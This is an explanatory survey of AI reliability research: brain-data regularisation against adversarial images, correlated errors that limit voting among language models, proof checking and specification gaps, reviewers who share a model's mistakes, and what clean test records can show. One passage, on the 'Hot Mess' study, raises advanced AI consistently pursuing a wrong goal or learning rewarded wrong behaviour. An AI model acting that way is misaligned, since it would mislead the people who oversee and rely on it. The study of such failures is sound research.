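
Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, tried to give a network some of the brain's internal organisation. They recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice looking at 5,100 greyscale photographs. If two photographs produced similar activity in the mice, the training program penalised the network for representing them differently. At the same time, the network learned to classify a separate set of small pictures. With the heaviest random noise added to these pictures, it classified about 50 per cent correctly, while the same network trained without the brain data classified about 20 per cent correctly. Accuracy on clean pictures fell slightly.

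The controls make the benefit look smaller. In one control, Li and colleagues shuffled the mouse data so that the similarities were matched to the wrong pairs of photographs. In another, they used similarities from an ordinary image network instead of from a mouse. The table shows the typical change per pixel that an attack needed to cause a mistake, converted to steps out of 255.

| Extra training target | Change needed to cause a mistake |
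|---|---|
| None | 0.64 |
| Ordinary image network | 0.71 |
| Shuffled mouse data | 0.77 |
| Mouse data | 0.87 |

Shuffled data produced more than half of the gain, though it contained no information about what a mouse sees in any photograph. The best adversarial training of the time raised the figure to about 7.4. The raw recordings were also too noisy to help much against random noise. The benefit appeared only after the researchers trained another network to predict the neurons' responses and used its smoother predictions instead.

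Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues later investigated what the networks had learned from the brain data. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (2023), they combined the coarse shapes of one image with the fine detail of another. The network trained on mouse data was more inclined to name the image that supplied the coarse shapes, as were networks that engineers had made robust in other ways. Blurring every picture before classifying it also protected against attacks and corruptions. A mouse's eyesight is much less sharp than a person's, so data from mice may teach a network to ignore the fine detail through which small attacks have much of their effect.

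Blurring explains less of the benefit from monkey data. Training a network on recordings from monkey V1 raised the average change needed to cause a mistake from 1.93 steps to 2.64, but it increased the network's preference for coarse shapes much less than training on mouse data did. A preference for coarse shapes can also be a drawback in tasks that depend on fine detail. A radiologist's AI assistant that had learned to ignore thin lines might be hard to attack but still miss a hairline fracture.

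Later stages of vision may be better to copy than the early layers. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) trained a network to match the inferior temporal cortex, where neurons respond to whole objects. They report that the network became more robust to attacks and more human-like in its behaviour, and they call for larger sets of recordings to increase these gains.

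Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, tried to extend this approach by matching three areas of the monkey visual system at once: V1, the intermediate area V4, and the inferior temporal cortex. They trained each version of a small network ten times and tested it on 19 kinds of corruption. The best of their three matching methods gave a statistically reliable improvement on four kinds: changed contrast, changed colour saturation, fog and frost. The method favoured in earlier work gave no such improvement on any of the 19 when applied to all three areas.

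Jain and colleagues repeated the training with shuffled recordings. With the method that earlier work had favoured, shuffling made the network much worse, even though the correct recordings had not made it better than a network trained without brain data. A network therefore needs to outperform both the shuffled version and one trained without brain data to show that the brain data helped. The best method outperformed both for contrast, fog and frost.

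Those three results are the best evidence that brain data can contribute more than smoothing does. Fog and lower contrast change an image's broad areas of light and dark, which blurring preserves. However, the network was shallow and classified only about 45 per cent of clean images correctly, and the study of the simulated retina and V1 found that accuracy got worse in simulated weather. Nobody has yet shown the same gains in the large image models that companies use.

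### Matching human judgements of similarity

Asking people which of three pictures is the odd one out is much easier than recording from thousands of neurons. Muttenthaler and colleagues used such judgements in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in Nature in 2025). They first trained a "teacher" network to imitate people's choices. They then used the teacher to produce judgements for a much larger number of pictures, and adjusted other image networks to organise pictures as the teacher did.

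A common way of training on such choices turns the similarity of each pair into a probability. Suppose a network gives a dog and a wolf a similarity of 2, and gives each of them a similarity of 0 to a truck. The probability that it picks the truck as the odd one out is

e² / (e² + e⁰ + e⁰) ≈ 0.79

If people pick the truck as the odd one out 95 per cent of the time, training moves the network's representations of the dog and the wolf closer together until their similarity is about 3.6. From many such choices, the network learns broad groupings, such as animals and vehicles, that ordinary training on separate labels doesn't teach directly.

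Muttenthaler and colleagues report that the adjusted networks agreed better with people and also did better on several machine-learning tasks, including some with unfamiliar kinds of images. This result is more promising than those from V1 because the method starts with large modern networks and improves them at useful work. Showing that the gain comes from human judgement, though, requires comparing each adjusted network with one that learned from an equally strong teacher without human data, because a network can benefit from copying a good teacher whatever the teacher's similarities are based on.

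The method could also teach a network to make human mistakes. People group things partly by appearance, so someone picking mushrooms may mistake a deadly death cap for an edible species it resembles. A network that shares this grouping would be less likely to confuse a mushroom with a truck, but might be more likely to confuse the two mushrooms. It could make fewer mistakes overall but make a dangerous human mistake more often.

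### Accuracy without likeness

Jain and colleagues describe a 2014 study which found that networks predicted activity in the visual cortex better as they got better at naming objects. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), Linsley and colleagues found that this trend had reversed, with more accurate modern networks predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex less well. They propose a training method to restore the likeness to the brain, but networks had already become more accurate while becoming less brain-like, so likeness is not necessary for accuracy.

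Being brain-like isn't necessary for robustness either. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* found that adversarial training made networks less like ordinary networks but brought them no closer to the higher visual areas of monkeys. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, however, reports that more robust networks match monkey V1 better. Part of the original correlation may therefore exist because robustness makes networks more like V1, in which case increasing their likeness to V1 need not improve robustness.

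Reznik and colleagues tested whether networks with adversarial training share people's categories. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two such networks gave different labels with high confidence, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks used to make the pictures matched an individual's choice about half the time, while the majority choice of other people matched it about 86 per cent of the time.

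The two networks compared on each picture always disagreed, and people had to choose between their two labels, so each choice agreed with exactly one network. The four networks were therefore bound to average about 50 per cent, and that figure alone doesn't count against them. A network with human-like categories would have done much better than the others, but none did. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time.

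### Images that mislead people

The plan to make networks robust by copying the brain assumes that the brain itself is hard to fool. People ignore the tiny image changes that fool ordinary networks, but an attacker designs those changes for a particular network. Reznik and colleagues cite several studies in which images designed to control adversarially trained networks also shifted people's judgements. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020) looked for small changes that would mislead primates and also tested those changes on artificial networks, including one with the V1 front end.

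An attacker can't inspect a person's neurons as thoroughly as a network's weights, which makes it difficult to compare their robustness fairly. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) raises the possibility that adversarially trained networks already match the robustness of the corresponding neurons in the brain. If so, much of people's apparent robustness may come from other advantages, such as being able to look again, move their heads, or use context to rule out a gibbon in a panda enclosure. A network that copies a brief burst of activity in the visual cortex would lack these advantages. If it copied that activity perfectly, images that mislead the visual cortex would presumably mislead the network too.

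### Copying only the good properties

The vision experiments are part of a larger programme. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault and colleagues consider several ways neuroscience could make AI safer. Besides copying the brain's representations of what it senses, engineers could train AI systems on recordings of brain activity, build simulated bodies and brains, copy the way human thought is organised, or use neuroscientists' methods to examine artificial networks. Because some of this work needs tools and data on a scale that few university laboratories could produce, Mineault and colleagues suggest that a national laboratory, a non-profit or an ambitious start-up should coordinate it. They argue that the investment would advance neuroscience even if the benefit to AI safety were small, and they acknowledge that many of the approaches are speculative.

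The main objection is that nobody knows how to copy the brain's robustness without its biases. Li and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they did not know which aspects of the mouse data had helped, and called this the most important question. Researchers have since identified some helpful properties, such as noise during training and a preference for coarse shapes, but engineers have been able to add these without any brain data, so copying the brain is often unnecessary once the useful property is understood.

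The programme would still be valuable as a source of ideas to test. Engineers might not have combined noise with fixed striped filters if neuroscientists had not studied V1, and the brain may have other useful properties that nobody has thought of adding to networks. But a network would deserve trust because it passed the tests, not because its design was inspired by the brain.

Biases may also be easier to avoid when copying the brain's vision than its reasoning. V1 responds to edges and stripes, and a copy of it contains no social stereotypes. Dapello and colleagues suggest in their 2020 paper that networks that behave more like people might have fewer hidden biases, since ordinary networks can amplify the stereotypes in their training data, but their experiments didn't test this. The biases that worry defenders of the inheritance view probably depend on memory, language and social experience,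 so copying the brain areas that handle these would be much more likely to reproduce the biases.

The vision experiments measure whether a network labels pictures correctly, not whether it gives sound medical advice, admits uncertainty or follows instructions. In vision, researchers also know the right answer after an attack, because a slightly altered picture of a panda still shows a panda. But a small change to a question can change its answer, as in the version of the Monty Hall puzzle with two sheep, so a model that ignored small changes would get some questions wrong. A comparable experiment on reasoning would train one language model to match recordings from people solving problems, a second to match shuffled recordings, and a third without recordings. Researchers would then test all three models on new trick questions and count both the mistakes that people also make and other mistakes.

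## Whether copies and checks can cancel the errors of learned systems

Engineers can compensate for an unreliable network by running several networks and taking the majority answer, as von Neumann proposed for unreliable parts, or by having something else check the output. But voting doesn't remove mistakes that most of the networks make, and a checker doesn't catch mistakes that it shares.

### The arithmetic of shared error

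Suppose three systems answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8 per cent, by von Neumann's formula for three copies. Now suppose that all three systems share half of their errors. The vote is always wrong on the questions with shared errors, which make up 5 per cent of the total. On the other 95 per cent, each system errs independently about 5.3 per cent of the time, so the majority is wrong on about 0.8 per cent of them. Altogether, the majority is wrong about 5.8 per cent of the time.

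| Systems voting | Error if all mistakes are independent | Error if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

No number of systems brings the last column below 5 per cent.

Real questions don't divide so neatly. A question may be hard for every system without defeating them all. If each system has a 40 per cent chance of getting it wrong, a large group will nearly always get it right, but if the chance is 60 per cent, a large group will nearly always get it wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives a formula for the error that remains with unlimited voters when difficulty varies in this way:

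remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

Here α is each system's error rate, ρ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the systems find the same questions hard, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the remaining error is about 1 per cent if ρ is 0.3, 3.5 per cent if ρ is 0.5, and 7.6 per cent if ρ is 0.8. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same limit from the probability that a question is so hard that each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

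Repeated attempts by one model also share errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studied competition mathematics, converts N attempts into an equivalent number of independent votes, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is now the average correlation between the attempts' errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as only 2.6 votes, and even an unlimited number would count as 3.3. In the paper's experiments, giving each attempt a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, didn't help.

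### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, and a voter compares the outputs. Software engineers once hoped that programs written this way would have independent errors. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more.

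Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Programs 3 and 20, from different universities, failed together on 325 tests, compared with an expected two or so.

Whether voting would have helped depends on which programs voted. Program 8 failed on 323 tests, and program 20 failed on all of those too. If the failing programs produced the same wrong outputs, a vote among programs 3, 8 and 20 would have been wrong on at least 325 tests, slightly more than program 8 alone. A vote among all 27 programs would never have been wrong, because no more than eight failed on any one test, but few projects could afford 27 versions.

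About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and checked for only one.

One explanation for shared faults is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. Another is that testing removes individual slips but leaves "typical human misconceptions" behind. Suppose a program starts with equal numbers of slips and misconceptions, and testing catches 90 per cent of the slips but only 20 per cent of the misconceptions. Misconceptions then make up almost 90 per cent of the remaining faults. Testing has improved the program, but it has also left fewer faults that a vote between this program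 and other tested programs could correct.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had less than a year of work experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what it had done and found. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may still work but may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independent failures.

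Two versions can also be useful without a vote if there is a safe action to take when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a railway control system around Gothenburg that turned the signals red if its two programs gave different results. A language model can do something similar by declining to answer. But if both programs make the same mistake, they agree and the signals stay green.

Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap that people are experimenting with multiple versions again. For the versions to cancel each other's errors, the models' mistakes would need to be more independent than the students' were.

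### Different models, same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one collection, with 71 models and four options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another, with 349 models and usually ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

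Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A developer who replaces three mediocre models with three excellent ones will get fewer mistakes, but voting will probably correct a smaller share of them.

Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Two models may choose the same plausible wrong option without having learned the mistake from the same text. Whether they did matters for explaining the error, but the vote is wrong either way.

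A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In a test of legal knowledge reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. These shared errors aren't the only reason for the gap, since the vote also gave the weakest models the same weight as the best one.

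On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, and the paper concludes that the group "knows" it. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because 15 models guessing at random on a test with four options per question would include the right answer 98.7 per cent of the time.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates variable from systematic error by having 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers varied independently around its average, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03, so averaging many answers would remove this variation. But the models' averages tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. Two models' average errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give extreme questions less influence.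 In three of four comparisons, pooling 14 or 15 models hardly reduced the systematic error, whereas it would have reduced independent errors nearly fourfold.

Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. But such cases seem to be rare. In the study of numerical estimates, removing the 5.5 per cent of questions with suspect official answers made little difference.

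Choosing dissimilar models slightly reduces the errors in a majority vote. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of dissimilar models with other groups of comparable ability. The dissimilar groups' votes gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. The reduction was 0.9 per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and was largest, at 4.3 per 100, on a very hard test called Humanity's Last Exam. On that exam, the dissimilar groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and got 1.2 fewer right, so they avoided mistakes mainly by failing to reach a majority.

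### How much of a model's error is variable

Averaging several answers from one model works best when most of its error varies from one answer to the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models each question at least 30 times to measure how much of their error varied. They wanted to know whether advanced AI would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that does something different each time. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety questions.

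When models reasoned for longer or took more actions, their mistakes were less consistent, so variation made up a larger share of their error. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But among a model's answers to the same question, the longer ones also varied more, even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models had a smaller variable share of error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. A larger model can have a higher variable share and still be less erratic. Suppose a small model has a systematic error of 30, in squared units, and a variable error of 10, while a large model has 5 of each. The large model's variable share is 50 per cent, compared with 25 for the small model, but its variable error is half as big and its total error a quarter as big.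 Averaging ten answers would reduce the small model's total from 40 to 31, and the large model's from 10 to 5.5.

Hägele and colleagues also checked that averaging works as the theory predicts. They combined up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. The variable error fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the systematic error did not change.

These results suggest that long tasks are good candidates for voting, but a system that acts in the world often can't try again. An office assistant, for example, can compare ten drafts of an email only before sending one. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers and, they believe, well-specified goals. If developers reward the wrong behaviour, the resulting error is systematic, and Hägele's team worries that such error would come to dominate as models improve. They tested models from 2025, and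 newer ones may have a different mix of errors.

### A million steps without a mistake

The most impressive success of voting among language models is MAKER. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right has practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

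MAKER requests one move at a time from a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini. Each request contains the positions of the disks, the previous move and the strategy to follow. The model returns the next move and the new positions. MAKER repeats the request until one answer has been returned three more times than any other, then goes on to the next move.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that gives the right answer a winning lead of k. Swapping the right and wrong votes produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. Because the winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, the swapped sequence is less probable by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The right answer therefore wins with probability

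1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote is right 999 times in 1,000 and mistakes are independent, the required lead has an enormous effect:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Raising the required lead by one vote allows a task about a thousand times longer. In the actual run, MAKER solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

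The method needs small steps because complete answers must match. If each request covered 1,000 moves, an answer would be entirely right only 37 per cent of the time. If it covered 10,000 moves, that would happen about once in 22,000 attempts. The number of requests needed to get enough matching right answers therefore grows exponentially with the number of moves in each.

The software must also recognise when two answers are the same. This is easy for "move disk 2 from peg 2 to peg 1", but the same legal argument can be worded in many different ways. A person or another model would have to decide whether two arguments match, and that judgement could be wrong too. The right answer must also be more likely than any single wrong one, because if a wrong answer is the most likely, adding votes makes it more likely to win.

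Some moves were harder than others. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that confused answers tended to be long or badly formatted, so the software discarded any answer with a formatting error or more than 750 word fragments. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In some answers, the model read the list of disks on a peg from top to bottom instead of bottom to top. It therefore took disk 14 to be on top, when disk 2 was, and moved disk 13 onto it. These answers contained the same illegal move but listed the new positions differently, so the software counted them as separate candidates, which split the wrong vote and helped the right answer win.

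Every request MAKER sent to its models also included the strategy for solving the puzzle. If the strategy had been wrong, the models would all have followed it and agreed on the wrong moves. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can think of one, and that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. In a preliminary experiment, they let models break up multiplication problems themselves. With enough voting, the system solved every five-digit problem in the test and 95 per cent of the six-digit ones. It is not yet known how many useful tasks can be divided into such clear steps.

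### Proofs and other checks

A check is more useful than another copy's vote if it doesn't share the weaknesses of whatever produced the answer. A calculator adds 34957 and 70764 by a fixed procedure, so it won't repeat a sum that a language model has learned wrongly from its training text. But the result will still be wrong if those were the wrong numbers to add. Running a program on test cases also catches many mistakes, though only on the inputs somebody thought to try.

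A proof checker is a small program that confirms that every step of a proof follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. A mathematician or a model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a fluent style that might sway a human reader has no effect on the checker. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again.

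Automated checking lets people rely on work that is too long to read in practice. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, in 13 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 450 days.

Properties of software can also be proved. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use) and found bugs that people had missed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 small test programs and show that each one exits normally on every input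 under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

Testing could never cover so many inputs. There are about 10²⁴ possible inputs of just ten bytes, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 38 million years to test them all. A proof covers them all at once because its reasoning about the code applies to any input.

The guarantee applies only to those test programs and to a mathematical model of a particular kind of processor and operating system, so a fault in the real hardware could break it. It also doesn't cover whether a library does its job. An image library that turned every photograph into a black rectangle would satisfy the proof if it never crashed. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is now to specify what the software should do and to model its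 surroundings correctly.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes fed random inputs to a compression program with a Lean proof of correctness and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run. The proof did not cover the runtime.

*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) suggests checking an AI-written proof in three stages: whether the checker accepts it, whether it is about the specification at all, and whether the specification matches what people wanted. Software can do the first check, and it can partly do the second by looking for references to the specification. The third is harder. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the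 same items as the input.

Language models make mistakes of this kind when they write specifications. *VERINA* (2025) gives the example of a program that takes a list and a number k. A model's specification required k to be smaller than the number of different items in the list, but k can also equal that number. With three different items, the specification would leave out the valid case k = 3. A proof based on it could be flawless without covering what the program does in that case.

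Shared error can return at this stage. Suppose a museum asks for software that gives visitors under 18 a discount, and a model takes this to include 18-year-olds. If the same model writes the program, the tests and the specification, all three will probably contain the mistake, and the proof checker will confirm that they agree. A specification from a different source would be a better safeguard, although Knight and Leveson's experiment with students showed that people working separately can misunderstand the same thing.

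### Human checkers

People check much of what AI systems produce, and they also catch fewer mistakes when they would make the same ones themselves. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and a reviewer overlooks a tenth of them at random, so 10 get through. If an equally careful reviewer would have made 50 of the same mistakes, that reviewer accepts all 50 and overlooks a tenth of the rest, so 55 get through.

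Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used language models as judges. A judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever its own answer was wrong in the same way, so it overrated models that were less accurate than itself. They didn't test human judges, but anyone who marks an answer by comparing it with their own should be prone to the same error. A reviewer who believes a popular medical myth may well approve a model's answer that repeats it.

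People more easily spot mistakes they would never make themselves. Anyone who looked at move 10,241 in the Towers of Hanoi could tell that disk 13 can't go on top of disk 2. But nobody could have predicted that the system would get this move wrong when it got thousands of similar ones right. This matters because reviewers seldom have time to check everything, and they concentrate on what people find difficult.

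Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and 200 of the questions look hard to people. If the mistakes are human-like, 80 of them are in answers to those 200 questions, and a reviewer recognises half of the mistakes in the answers they check. If the mistakes are unfamiliar, they are spread evenly over all the answers, but the reviewer recognises 95 per cent of the mistakes in the answers they check.

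| What the reviewer checks | Human-like mistakes caught | Unfamiliar mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers | 50 | 95 |
| The 200 that look hard | 40 | 19 |

A machine that makes unfamiliar errors is therefore useful to a person who checks all its answers, but risky for someone who checks only the hard cases. Current models make both familiar and unfamiliar errors, so reviewers should also check some answers that seem too easy to get wrong.

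Reviewers who see the machine's answer first may also lose their independence, as people did in the hiring experiments that Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe. A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the model's is less influenced by it, and can treat a disagreement as a reason to stop and investigate, like a red signal on the Gothenburg railway. This takes more time than approving a suggestion, and it still misses errors that the doctor and the model share.

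## How much trust tests and human-like errors can justify

Reviewers can't check everything, so users eventually have to rely on a system's record in formal tests or years of ordinary use. That record often supports less confidence than people assume, especially if a single failure could kill someone.

### What a clean test record proves

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, which they call the rule of three. A medical chatbot that answers all 300 questions on a test correctly could therefore still have an error rate of 1 per cent. To rule out an error rate above one in a million, it would have to answer about 3 million questions without a mistake. A single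 mistake would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, so the test would have to be more than 50 per cent longer to rule out the same error rate.

Some safety targets are much too strict for such tests to verify. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand machines about 342 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical methods can't establish reliability at this level. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, add that the most critical software usually goes into service without a rigorous demonstration that it meets its target. Littlewood, in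 *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that developers find and fix, but this still requires far too much testing. The other is to combine separately written programs. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, they fail together only once in 10 billion hours, and testing each one takes only 300,000 hours. But if one in a thousand of the first program's failures also affects the second, they fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the target allows. To rule this out by testing, engineers would have to watch the pair for billions of hours, which the shortcut was meant to avoid.

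An engineer with no other evidence can also infer little about the future from a record without failures. If the engineer starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A machine that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has about a 91 per cent chance of running without failure for the next 100, but only a 50 per cent chance for the next 1,000. Knowing how the machine works can justify more confidence, but engineers usually know much less about how a trained network works than about how a bridge does.

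The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble actual use and that the system stays the same. A chatbot's success on 300 exam questions is little evidence of how well it will answer frightened patients who leave out half their symptoms. If the developer retrains the model after the test, the result strictly applies only to the old version.

### What driverless cars have shown

Driving is one of the few dangerous jobs in which learned systems have a long public record. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as those drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would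 take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

By June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it published.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
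|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 440 | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 |

Luck can't explain these differences. Waymo had only three of the most serious crashes. Even if that was lucky, its underlying rate is very unlikely to be high enough to produce more than about nine, which would still be about 85 per cent fewer than expected. The comparison includes crashes that other drivers caused. It uses crash reports that US regulators require, and Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation.

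Waymo does not claim to have shown a reduction in deaths, because it has not driven far enough. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo had caused none, it would have driven slightly less than the 275 million miles required by Kalra and Paddock's standard. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide useful evidence much sooner.

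The record also covers only ordinary streets, not freeways, in cities with little snow. Analysts observe that the cars stay on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Staff can give a car additional information in confusing situations. The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the results don't show that the cars are safer than a careful driver. Waymo also pools the miles of many software versions. It justifies each new version with tests before release and uses the road record to check whether those tests were adequate.

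Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, as well as fewer of them. They had 97 per cent fewer single-vehicle injury crashes than expected from human drivers, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end ones. Rear-end collisions made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so these figures can't show how many crashes resulted from its own mistakes. They do show that a machine can be much safer than the average driver and still have a different mix of crashes.

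### Average success and repeated success

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) by their time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. That is a remarkable ability, but an agent that fails half of its tasks at that length is not reliable at them.

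In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. Suppose the chance of failure is the same in every minute of a task. Success then falls with length as radioactive atoms decay, and an agent with a 27-hour horizon completes a task of t hours with probability

0.5^(t/27)

This gives a horizon of about 8.7 hours at 80 per cent success and 23 minutes at 99 per cent. These figures illustrate the model and are not measurements. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord himself has since concluded that agents probably don't fail at a constant rate.

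Later analyses raised t/27 to a power κ, which allows the apparent failure rate to rise or fall with task length. A κ below 1 means the apparent rate falls, and Zhao cites estimates between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. If half of all 27-hour tasks fail, a κ below 1 makes the high-reliability horizons shorter, because more of the failures happen near the start and so also affect short tasks.

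| Success rate | Horizon if κ = 1 | Horizon if κ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

Measured horizons can fall even faster as the required success rate rises. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50 per cent success but only about one hour at 80 per cent. The 14.5-hour estimate was very uncertain, and the following month Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a revised estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR doesn't report a horizon at 99 per cent because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. By the rule of three, showing 99 per cent success at even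 a single task length would require about 300 attempts without a failure.

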